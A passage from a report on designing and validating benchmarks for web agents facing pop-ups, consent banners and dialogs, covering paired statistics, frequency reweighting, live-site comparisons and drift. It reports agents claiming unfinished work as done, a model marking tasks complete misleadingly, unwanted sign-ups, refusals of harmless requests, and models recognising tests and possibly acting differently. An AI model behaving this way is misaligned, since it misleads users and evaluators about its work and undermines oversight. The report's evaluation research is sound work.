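Publishing fixed test pages creates another problem, because they can end up in companies' training data. An agent trained on these pages may know where each cross is, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new pages. Training and test pages can also overlap within a single project. Huang and colleagues drew the two sets from different parts of Google's crawl, yet 136 of the 2,500 test pages had the same address as a training page. They removed these pages before reporting results.

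Sun and colleagues trained their own agent on 128 tasks from AgentHijack and then tested it on the benchmark. It completed 21.5% of tasks with pop-ups, compared with 10.3% for the model it was based on. If the 128 tasks were still in the test set, part of this gain may come from having trained on them.

Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the program and a practice set, and keeping the scored test's records and random seeds private. The two sets should share no websites, because pages from one site often use the same banner. Huang and colleagues' second test set shared no addresses, files or domains with the training data. Different sites may still use the same consent tool, but an agent that has learned how a common tool works will benefit on the real web too.

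Replacing the text before each round also helps, and takes little work once the program exists. But if an agent has memorised layouts, new wording won't be enough, so developers should draw new records as well. Scores from different rounds then come from different pages, so developers need to run at least one unchanged agent on both sets of pages to see whether the new set is harder.

The practice set can also reveal leakage. Suppose developers draw a public practice set and a private set in the same way, and distractors lower an agent's success rate by 4 percentage points on the public pages and 10 on the private ones. If other agents' success rates drop about equally on both sets, and this agent's gap is larger than chance would explain, it has probably learned the public pages.

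## Weighting the results and deciding how often to show each distractor

After building the test pages, developers have to decide how many times to test each distractor and how much each result should count in the final score. These choices depend on how much an agent's results vary from run to run, and on how far the frequency of distractors in the test differs from that in real use.

### Comparing clean and distracted runs

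Developers should calculate the success drop for each task separately and then average over all tasks. Pairing clean and distracted runs in this way reduces random error because a task that is hard on a clean page is usually hard on a distracted one too, so much of its difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for two models tested on the same questions. The same formula works for one agent under two conditions:

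SE = √(SE_clean² + SE_dist² − 2 · r · SE_clean · SE_dist)

Here r is the correlation between clean and distracted scores across tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 200 tasks on clean pages and 70% with distractors. Without pairing, the standard error of the 10-point drop is 4.3 points. With pairing and r = 0.5, it is 3.1 points, about the same improvement as doubling the number of tasks.

McNemar's test shows whether a paired drop could be chance. It ignores tasks with the same result in both conditions and compares the b tasks that the agent solved only with distractors with the c tasks that it solved only without them:

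χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For GPT-4o in the Android tests by Chen and colleagues, b was 22 and c was 35. That gives 13² / 57 = 2.96, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 8.6-point drop they measured could therefore be due to chance, even with 152 tasks.

Tasks on the same website are also not independent, since one confusing menu can cause failures on all of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. The correction matters for Bai and colleagues' results because their 149 tasks share only ten websites.

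### Success in one attempt, any attempt or every attempt

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld's desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs.

A distractor's apparent effect therefore depends on the measure used. The table extends the earlier example of an agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 50%, assuming independent runs and the same rate on every task.

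| Measure | Clean | Distracted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one of three runs | 99.2% | 87.5% | 11.7 points |
| Mean success rate per run | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Success in all three runs | 51.2% | 12.5% | 38.7 points |

Wu and colleagues chose the first measure because, in a pilot study, three runs were enough to capture a success on clean tasks. They already have three runs per task, so they could report the other two measures without new tests.

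Distractors may also make an agent less consistent without changing its average much. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced two of the three runs for each task with runs on desktops with cosmetic changes. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while its mean success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5's results also fell, but not significantly, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

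Repeating runs makes the average score more precise only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a second run per task reduces the variance of the average by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. Even unlimited repeats can't remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. With a fixed number of runs, developers get a more precise average by adding tasks than by repeating old ones. They still need repeats to measure consistency, or when new tasks are expensive to build.

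Extra repeats are most useful on tasks with unstable results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent, run five times on 32 test cases, passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16. A team that repeats only the unstable tasks should average the runs within each task first, so that those tasks don't count more than the others.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks, and an unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by Bjarnason et al.'s calculations, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per task and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. A consent banner that lowers success by one point would be similarly hard to measure.

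Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero may not remove the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at that setting, and one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the same change made two computer-use agents more consistent and one less consistent. Miller advises against the change unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

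### Weighting results back to real frequencies

A benchmark can show distractors more or less often than the web does and still estimate average performance, as long as its developers correct for the difference. The simplest way is a stratified average, which divides the runs into groups and weights each group by its real frequency:

Δ = Σ_h P_h · D_h

- h is a group of runs with the same distractors, such as "consent banner only".
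- P_h is the share of real tasks that fall into this group, according to the exposure estimates.
- D_h is the mean success drop in the group.

Tasks without distractors have a drop of zero by definition, so they need only clean runs. If a distractor's effect depends on the kind of site, each group should pair a distractor with a kind of site, as in "consent banner on a hotel site".

Importance weights make the same correction run by run. Each run gets the weight w = p/q, where p is the real frequency of its distractors and q is their frequency in the test. If a banner appears in 60% of real tasks but 30% of test runs, each run with the banner counts twice. The estimate is the weighted average of the results. The main condition, given in Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), is that q must be above zero wherever p is, because weighting can't account for a situation that the benchmark never showed.

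Unequal weights make the average less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_e = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all weights are the same and approaches one if a single run has nearly all the weight. Owen describes a simulation with 10,000 samples in which one sample had 43% of the weight and the effective sample size was 4.9. To prevent this, developers can draw a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution. If they draw half the runs that way, no weight can exceed 2.

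### A distractor in 0.5% of tasks

Suppose a dialog offering a paid trial appears in 0.5% of real tasks, and an agent completes 80% of tasks without the dialog and 40% with it. The agent also signs the user up for the trial in 30% of runs with the dialog, and never in runs without it. It therefore creates unwanted subscriptions in 0.5% × 30% = 0.15% of all tasks.

If developers draw 1,000 runs at the real frequencies, the dialog appears in about five of them. They could instead show it in 200 runs and leave it out of the other 800. Each run with the dialog then has a weight of 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025, and each run without it has a weight of 0.995 / 0.8 ≈ 1.24.

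| Standard error of | 1,000 proportional runs | 200 deliberate and 800 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the dialog | 22 points | 3.5 points |
| Overall success rate | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Rate of unwanted subscriptions | 0.12 points | 0.016 points |

The deliberate runs make the estimate of the overall success rate slightly less precise, because the dialog accounts for only 0.2 points of it. But they show the dialog's effect, which five runs are too few to do. They also measure unwanted subscriptions so precisely that proportional sampling would need about 57,000 runs to match them.

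The second design has an effective sample size of 808, which describes the precision of the overall success rate well but greatly understates the precision of the subscription results. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula does not take into account the quantity being estimated. The same weights can estimate one average precisely and another poorly, so developers should publish a standard error for each result.

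Robotics researchers use importance weights for the same reason. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 trials, so ordinary testing would produce one failure about every 2,800 trials on average.

### Dividing the runs among distractors

For the most precise overall average, a group should get more runs if it is common or if its results vary widely. This is Neyman allocation, and SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives the formula:

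share of runs for group h = N_h · S_h / Σ_i N_i · S_i

N_h is the size of the group, and developers can use the group's real frequency for this. S_h is the standard deviation of the group's results, which they can estimate from a small pilot test.

The next table divides 600 distracted runs among three groups in an invented example. Consent banners appear in 50% of tasks, newsletter dialogs in 15%, and cookie walls in 1%. The remaining 34% of tasks have no distractor. The standard deviation of the success drop is 0.3 for consent banners, 0.6 for newsletter dialogs, and 0.7 for cookie walls.

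| Allocation | Banner | Dialog | Cookie wall | Standard error, overall drop | Standard error, cookie-wall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 455 | 136 | 9 | 1.1 points | 23 points |
| Neyman | 364 | 219 | 17 | 1.0 points | 17 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.2 points | 5 points |

The course notes *Stratified Sampling* point out that equal allocation suits comparisons between groups but makes the overall mean less precise. In this example, the overall mean loses only a little precision, while the estimate for cookie walls becomes much more precise. Running each distractor equally often is therefore a reasonable default, provided that the final score weights each one by its real frequency.

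### When frequencies decide a ranking

Bai and colleagues' results show how the weights can change which model comes first. On clean pages, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but pop-ups lowered its score more. If pop-ups affect a share p of tasks, the expected percentages of checkpoints passed are

GPT-5.2: 55.5 − 15.7p

Claude Opus 4.5: 55.0 − 12.7p

The scores are equal when 3.0p = 0.5, so the order reverses once pop-ups affect more than one task in six.

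| Share of tasks with pop-ups | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| 10% | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| 40% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 39.8% | 42.3% |

Both models date from 2025, and the gaps between their scores are small for a test of 149 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, the standard error of a single score would be about 4 points. Bai and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. The calculation shows that a ranking can depend on how often distractors appear, but it can't establish which of these two models handles pop-ups better.

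How often distractors appear matters mainly when models have similar scores. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models tested, only three change order between clean pages and pages with pop-ups, and the top three models stay the same.

Equal weighting can give rare disturbances as much influence as common ones. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 43.7% to 41.7% when all seven settings are averaged. Two of those settings have buttons that need a double click, which is unusual on the web, and without them GPT-5.2 leads by 47.9% to 47.6%.

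### Average performance, causes of failure and rare harm

Researchers disagree about which conditions a benchmark should emphasise, largely because they want to learn different things from it.

Representative tests predict average performance. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book hotels needs to know how often it will fail, and that depends on how often each obstacle appears. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) warns that a benchmark made of convenient, clean or popular cases may not measure how trustworthy an agent is in use. It proposes choosing scenarios by how often they arise and how serious a failure would be.

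Stress tests are better than representative runs at finding the cause of a failure. In a representative run, a banner, a dialog and a slow page may all appear, and any of them could explain a failure. Bai and colleagues apply one disturbance at a time to separate these effects. On pages that required a double click, about 96% of runs contained the same action two or more times in a row, compared with 58% on clean pages. Agents kept repeating a click that didn't work, which is worth fixing even though buttons that need a double click are rare. A stress test also doesn't need a crawl, so it goes out of date more slowly as the web changes.

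Worst-case tests are meant to limit harm from rare events, which an average can hide. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. The paper treats safety as a hard constraint, following fields such as aviation, where the American regulator's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

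Developers can use the same runs for representative and stress testing. They can show each distractor often enough to study its effect, then weight the results by each distractor's real frequency to calculate the average. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach, over-representing difficult situations in the tests and using weights to restore their natural frequency.

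For others to do the same, a benchmark's published data must include the distractors and result of every run, along with p and q. Users could then replace p with their own frequencies and reweight the same test runs. If a consent banner lowers an agent's success by 12 points when it appears, it lowers average success by 8.9 points when it appears in 74% of tasks, roughly the rate on popular global sites opened from Germany. On South Korea's local sites, where the rate is about 1.8%, it lowers average success by 0.2 points.

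This works only if the test covers the situations that occur in use. Testing a banner and a dialog separately can't show what happens when both appear, a limitation Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests. Each distractor must also be realistic. A test with a close button smaller than any on the web may help developers find a weakness, but its result gets zero weight in the average.

Reweighting can also help estimate rare harm, but only from known distractors. If a test of n runs produces no harmful action, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For a thousand harmless runs, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful actions in a million tasks. If the only plausible source of harm is a dialog that appears in 0.5% of tasks, 200 harmless runs with that dialog limit the rate to 1.5% when it appears. The limit across all tasks is then 0.005 × 1.5% = 0.0075%, or 75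 in a million.

This calculation relies on frequency, which also matters for worst cases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) argues that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events occur, not on whether they are possible. But a crawl can't measure the frequency of a distractor that nobody has thought to look for. Finding such cases takes a deliberate search, and developers should report its results separately from the average.

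### How uncertainty in the crawl affects the score

The frequencies are themselves estimates, so their errors carry over into the final score. For one distractor with frequency P and success drop D, the standard error of its contribution is approximately

SE(P · D) ≈ √((D · SE_P)² + (P · SE_D)²)

Suppose a newsletter dialog appears in 20% of tasks, with a standard error of 3 points, and lowers success by 30 points, with a standard error of 5. It then contributes 6 points to the overall drop. The crawl adds an error of 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 points and the test runs add 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, which combine in quadrature to about 1.3. Four times as many test runs would reduce the combined error to 1.0, but further runs could not bring it below 0.9. At that stage, a larger crawl or more hand-labelled pages would be a better use of the team's money.

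Survey statisticians have worked on a similar problem. Li, Schreuder and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Strata Means in Double Sampling with Corrections Based on Second-Phase Sampling*, used a second, smaller sample to correct group estimates from a large first one, much as hand labels correct a detector's count. They compared a formula for the resulting variance with the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data. For a distractor benchmark, the bootstrap could work as follows:

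1. Draw sites at random from the crawl, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Do the same with the hand-labelled pages, and recalculate the detector's error rates and the corrected frequencies.
3. Draw websites from the benchmark in the same way, keeping the clean and distracted runs of each task together, and recalculate the success drops.
4. Calculate the final score, repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

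This range covers only random error, not the effect of crawling from the wrong country or missing sites that block crawlers. Developers can at least recalculate the score with frequencies from other crawls and publish the results side by side.

When comparing two agents, the most useful figure may be the distractor frequency at which their ranking changes. Of the invented agents from earlier, A loses 4 points to a consent banner and 30 to a newsletter dialog, while B loses 12 and 10. If the banner appears in 60% of tasks, A has the smaller drop as long as the dialog appears in fewer than 24%. A crawl that puts the dialog's frequency between 6% and 16% is precise enough to rank them, but a range of 12% to 28% is too wide because it includes 24%.

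## Testing whether the artificial environment predicts behaviour on the real web

The margin of error on a benchmark score accounts for random variation in the crawl and the runs, but not for the possibility that agents behave differently on the built pages than on the real web. Psychologists have argued about a similar gap between the laboratory and daily life since the end of the nineteenth century, usually under the name "ecological validity".

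### What "the real web" has to mean

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it narrowly to mean the correlation between a sensory cue and the object or property it indicates.

On a web page, a cross is a cue that a button closes a dialog. Suppose a crawler clicks 200 buttons on newsletter dialogs. Of the 100 with a cross, 90 close the dialog, and of the 100 without one, 20 do. The correlation is

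(90 × 80 − 10 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 110 × 90) = 0.70

A benchmark has to preserve how well an item's appearance predicts its function, as well as how often the item appears. Suppose half of the buttons have a cross, both in the test environment and on the web. If every cross in the test environment closes something and no other button does, the correlation there between having a cross and closing something is 1. An agent that just clicks crosses will then do better in the test than on the web, where the correlation is lower.

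Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean something closer to representative design, another of Brunswik's ideas. Psychologists already sampled people from a population, and Brunswik wanted them to also sample tasks and situations from a "target ecology" that they had described beforehand.

Holleman and colleagues find that researchers often skip this description and say only that a study does or doesn't resemble the "real world". They cite Kenneth Hammond's objection that the phrase has no defined properties, so nobody can tell what a result is supposed to generalise to. In an early dispute of this kind, Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills hadn't named anything concrete that was wrong with them. Someone who calls a test page unrealistic should likewise name the property that differs.

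A benchmark for agents that book hotels could replace "the real web" with a statement like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Hotel bookings that users delegate, in the proportions found in an agent's logs |
| Sites | The 1,000 hotel sites that the agent visits most |
| Browser | Fresh Chromium profile in Frankfurt, window of 1,280 × 720 pixels |
| Agent | Model, surrounding program, and input (screenshots, page code or both) |
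| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Result to predict | Drop in the success rate of a single run |
| Accuracy required | Within 3 percentage points of the drop on live sites |

The last two rows make realism a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Developers can check this prediction with four tests, each of which can miss errors that another would catch.

### Comparing frequencies on fresh pages

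The cheapest check compares the built pages with real pages that played no part in building them. Developers crawl new sites from the target population with the same settings, then count the distractors on both sets. They should compare single frequencies first, then combinations. One measure of the overall difference is the total variation distance, where p and q are the shares of combination i in the two sets:

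distance = ½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In this invented example, a consent banner appears on 50% of pages in both sets and a newsletter dialog on 20%.

| On the page | Built pages | Fresh pages | Success drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner only | 40% | 30% | 5 points |
| Dialog only | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 30 points |
| Neither | 40% | 50% | 0 points |

The individual frequencies match exactly, but the distance is 20%. The distance also limits the error in the score, because the average drop can be wrong by at most the distance times the range of the drops, here 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. The actual error is 1.5 points, since the average drop is 6.0 points on the built pages and 7.5 on the fresh ones.

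Two random halves of a single crawl also differ by chance, and the distance between them grows with the number of combinations. Developers should calculate this distance for many random splits and worry only if the distance between the built pages and the fresh ones is clearly larger.

This test can't detect anything that the crawler doesn't record. If the detector misses dialogs inside frames, it misses them on both sets of pages, and the frequencies may still agree. An artificial page can also have the right distractors in the right places but a close button that doesn't work.

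### Telling built pages from real ones

People or a trained classifier may detect differences between built and real pages that nobody thought to count. To check, developers can mix equal numbers of built and real pages of the same type and have the people or the classifier label each one. They should train the classifier on one set of sites and test it on another, or it may just memorise how particular sites look. If the two kinds of page are indistinguishable, accuracy will be close to 50%, usually between 45% and 55% with 400 independent test pages.

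If a classifier can accurately separate artificial pages from real ones, developers should find out which features it relied on. It could be relying only on the invented hotel names, which probably matter little to an agent's success, or on a more serious flaw, such as the odd element IDs in MIRAGE-Bench's inserted pop-ups. Developers should then remove those features from some pages and see whether agents act differently. Training separate classifiers on screenshots and page code would show whether the pages differ in appearance, code or both.

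Low accuracy is also weak evidence, because the judge may be bad at the task. Most participants in SusBench believed that the inserted dark patterns belonged to the websites, but they saw only the screen. An agent that reads page code could notice differences that aren't visible on the screen.

### Comparing scores with live performance

The most direct check is to run the same agents on live sites and compare the results. Live bookings and purchases have real consequences, so the runs need a safe stopping point. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would submit the order or application. When an agent sends this request, the software records its contents and blocks it. Until then, the agent works on the real site, including its banners and dialogs. The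 method stopped the final request in every human reference run, but it can't cover tasks with several irreversible steps.

Scoring runs on the real web is harder than in a sandbox, where a program can inspect the final state. ClawBench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and human reviewers passed 13. They agreed on 85% of the verdicts, but the 23 disagreements account for all 10 of the judge's passes and all 13 of the reviewers', so they never passed the same run. Agents' own reports are also unreliable. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) counted 400 finished attempts that had lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

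**Correlating drops.** A high correlation between benchmark scores and live scores can mislead, because capable agents tend to do well everywhere. Across the eight models Bai and colleagues tested, scores on clean pages correlate at 0.86 with scores on pages with pop-ups. A benchmark with no distractors would therefore have predicted the pop-up scores fairly well, even though it measured nothing about pop-ups.

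A stricter comparison controls for general ability. Developers fit a line that predicts an agent's score with distractors from its score without them, then record how far each agent lies above or below the line. In Bai and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 scored 4.2 points below the line with pop-ups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.5 points above it. If the test environment is valid, the same agents should lie above and below the line on live sites. This comparison requires many agents with different scores. On Artificial Analysis' 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98%, so a ranking of the three would be mostly noise. Such high scores do make a single agent's drop easier to measure, because few of its failures with distractors would have happened without them.

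Developers could approximate a distractor-free run on a live site by installing a browser extension that removes banners and dialogs before the agent sees them. If they switch it on in a random half of the runs, the difference in the agent's behaviour between the two halves estimates the effect of whatever the extension removes. Some sites also show a dialog to only a random share of visitors, which allows the same comparison without an extension.

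Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,100 runs in each half. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that running 300 live tasks cost $171 with GPT-5 in one agent program and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, or $0.57 and $5.26 per task. At those prices, 2,200 runs would cost about $1,250 to $11,600. A company could afford this, but it is too expensive to repeat for every small change. The extension may also break some pages, which would make distractors look less harmful than they are.

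### Evidence on transfer

An agent that copes well with synthetic pop-ups may not cope as well with real ones, particularly if it has trained on pop-ups from the same generator used in the test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem in image recognition. It tested 204 models under 213 conditions, some using artificially altered images, for example with noise or blur, and others using naturally different images, such as newly collected photographs. Models that coped better with the artificial changes often did no better on the natural ones, after adjusting for their accuracy on the standard test images.

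Most of the evidence on agents comes from studies that used live or user-chosen tasks for other purposes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Human reviewers judged that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of them, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed between 28% and 31%. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on the older WebVoyager benchmark.

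WebVoyager and the new benchmark both run on live sites, so the difference between their results is not a gap between the laboratory and the web. Xue and colleagues attribute it to WebVoyager's easier tasks, fewer sites and unreliable automatic scoring. A simple program that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on the new benchmark. Xue and colleagues mention pop-ups only briefly. They attribute the extra steps agents took on failed tasks mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows, without separating the two. They also removed sites with strong bot protection, so the tasks contain fewer obstacles than the web does.

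*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying distractors. Users submitted tasks, watched two agents attempt each one on the live web, and marked the steps that went wrong. Three problems recurred in the 109 usable comparisons, including trouble closing pop-up banners. In a follow-up, five models were given 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner.

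DeepSeek-R1, the only model that received no screenshots, never noticed the banner but marked tasks as complete most often. Anupam and colleagues conclude that the model misled users. But the tasks only asked for information such as headlines, and an agent that reads page code may find a headline behind a banner. Without runs that omit the banner and a check of the answers, the experiment can't show whether the banner caused any failures. DeepSeek-R1 also came first in the users' votes on the original 109 tasks, so failing to notice banners evidently didn't hurt it much there.

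In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Users set a task on a cloud desktop, watched two anonymous agents attempt it, and chose the better one. Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks, but their comparison with OSWorld covers only five agents. The agents that users ranked first to fifth came first, third, fourth, second and fifth on OSWorld, a rank correlation of 0.7. Random orderings of five agents would give a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time, so the result is compatible with anything from no relation to a close one.

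In their other, more informative analysis, they divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, and the agents ranked differently in the two groups. The mix of tasks can therefore change the ranking even when the platform and the voting method stay the same. A developer who finds that sandbox and live rankings differ should rule out a difference in tasks before blaming the distractors.

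ClawBench's scores are far lower than those on established benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of its live tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, while both completed well over half of the clean tasks in AnTrap's Android emulator. Zhang and colleagues list several causes, including bot detection, refusals of harmless requests and agents that stopped before the final step, but they don't report how much banners or ads contributed. Work on a live product also doesn't have to be difficult, since Artificial Analysis' office tasks run in one too.

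News coverage can make weak evidence on live performance look stronger. In September 2026, TechRadar reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that none of 45 agents earned full marks and that agents often reach the checkout but can't complete a purchase. The article is based on a study by Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Decodo first scored how clearly each vendor documented ten functions, then tested selected claims. The low average for transactions, 0.43 out of 2, may therefore partly reflect missing documentation.

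Accounts of the study also conflict. Lagonsin names two products that documented both a completed purchase and a pause for the user's confirmation. Decodo's own paid article, *Speed is no longer a selling point for AI agents, caution is* (Juknys, 2026), reports three. Its summary states that most agents can now complete a purchase, although only six of the 45 received full marks for transactions. None of these accounts mentions a comparison with and without distractors.

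| Study | Where the agents worked | Does it isolate distractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 136 live sites | No |
| Anupam and colleagues, user tasks | Live web | No |
| Anupam and colleagues, BBC tasks | One live site with a banner | Partly, because there is no clean run |
| Wang and colleagues | Cloud desktops | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, ClawBench | 144 live sites | No |
| Decodo, as described by Lagonsin | Vendors' documents and selected workflows | No |
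| Bai and colleagues | Ten generated sites | Yes, but not on live sites |

The missing experiment would test the same agents on the same kinds of task, with and without distractors, both in a sandbox and on live sites. SusBench's insertions into live websites suggest that running the live-site tests is feasible.

### Agents that recognise a test

According to Holleman and colleagues, the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, unlike Brunswik, defined ecological validity by whether the environment that participants experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. A test page would fail this condition if the agent recognised it as a test, even if every distractor were an exact copy of a real one.

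Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models did better on agent tasks than on chats. But the researchers asked the question directly, so the result doesn't show that an agent booking a room would recognise a test without being asked, or that recognising one would change how it treats a newsletter dialog.

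An agent that suspects it is being tested could score higher or lower than it would on the real web. It might take more care to avoid unwanted subscriptions, and the benchmark would then understate the harm. It might also treat every odd dialog as a trap and abandon tasks that it would have finished on a real site.

Developers can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on signs that the environment is artificial by varying those signs while keeping the distractors the same. One version of a hotel site could have a local network address, placeholder photographs and a company with no history. Another could have an ordinary-looking domain, varied photographs and old customer reviews. If the distractors lower the agent's success rate more in one version than in the other, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the agent is responding to something other than the distractors. Developers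 can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. If they ask the agent directly whether it suspected a test, they should do so after the run, because asking beforehand would suggest the idea.

### Drift and how often to refresh

A distribution that was accurate at the time of the crawl will become less so as the web changes. Developers can measure this drift by crawling the same sites again with the same settings. Using the same sites makes small changes easier to detect than drawing a new sample. Suppose 2,000 sites are crawled twice, and 4% of them gain a consent banner while 2% lose one. The net increase of 2 points has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the two crawls used separate samples of 2,000 sites, with banners on about half the sites in each, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

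A fixed set of sites misses new sites and shifts in traffic, so each repeat also needs a fresh sample. The crawler's results can also drift because sites start blocking it, a browser update changes what loads, or a detector's word list goes out of date. Running the old and new versions of the crawler once on the same day separates these effects from changes in the web.

The best figure on how fast live tasks expire comes from Xue and colleagues, who checked 650 tasks from the Mind2Web dataset about two years after its publication in 2023. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. At a constant rate, that is about 8% per quarter, so a set of 200 live tasks would lose roughly 15 in its first three months. These figures reflect changes in site structure and content, and distractors may change at a different rate.

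Agents also change, so a successful comparison with live sites holds only for the agents tested, and a new model or a new type of input requires another comparison. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes research that the consultancy MERJ began in November 2025. Agent behaviour changed so much during the work that Zecchini treats each finding as evidence about only one version of an agent, since a scenario that failed in December might pass later.

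Zecchini's article advises site owners on making their sites work for agents, mainly through better accessibility. If many owners follow such advice, more close buttons will have proper labels in the page code, and agents that read the code will dismiss dialogs more easily. But advertisers have an incentive to make ads that agents read and act on. A crawler that looks like an ordinary visitor would miss any pages that sites serve only to agents, so part of every repeat crawl should use the agent itself.

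A reasonable schedule would update the weights more often than the pages:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Recrawl a fixed set of sites and a small fresh sample, then reweight existing runs |
| Every year | Draw new records, build new test pages, and repeat the comparisons with fresh pages |
| After a change in consent law, browser ad rules or a widely used consent tool | Recrawl the affected countries or sites at once |
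| When a new generation of agents appears | Repeat the comparison with live sites |

The three-month interval between crawls is a starting guess, which developers should adjust using the crawl results. If the new frequencies change the predicted drop in success by 0.4 points per quarter and developers can tolerate an error of 1 point, they can wait six months between crawls. If the prediction changes by 2 points per quarter, or two agents swap ranks, three months is too long. When a new kind of distractor appears, developers need to add new pages immediately, because reweighting the existing ones can't account for it.

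Developers should date every score, keep the old pages, and run an unchanged agent on both old and new pages. An open-weight model is a good choice for this agent because its files stay the same, while a company may update or withdraw a model it hosts.
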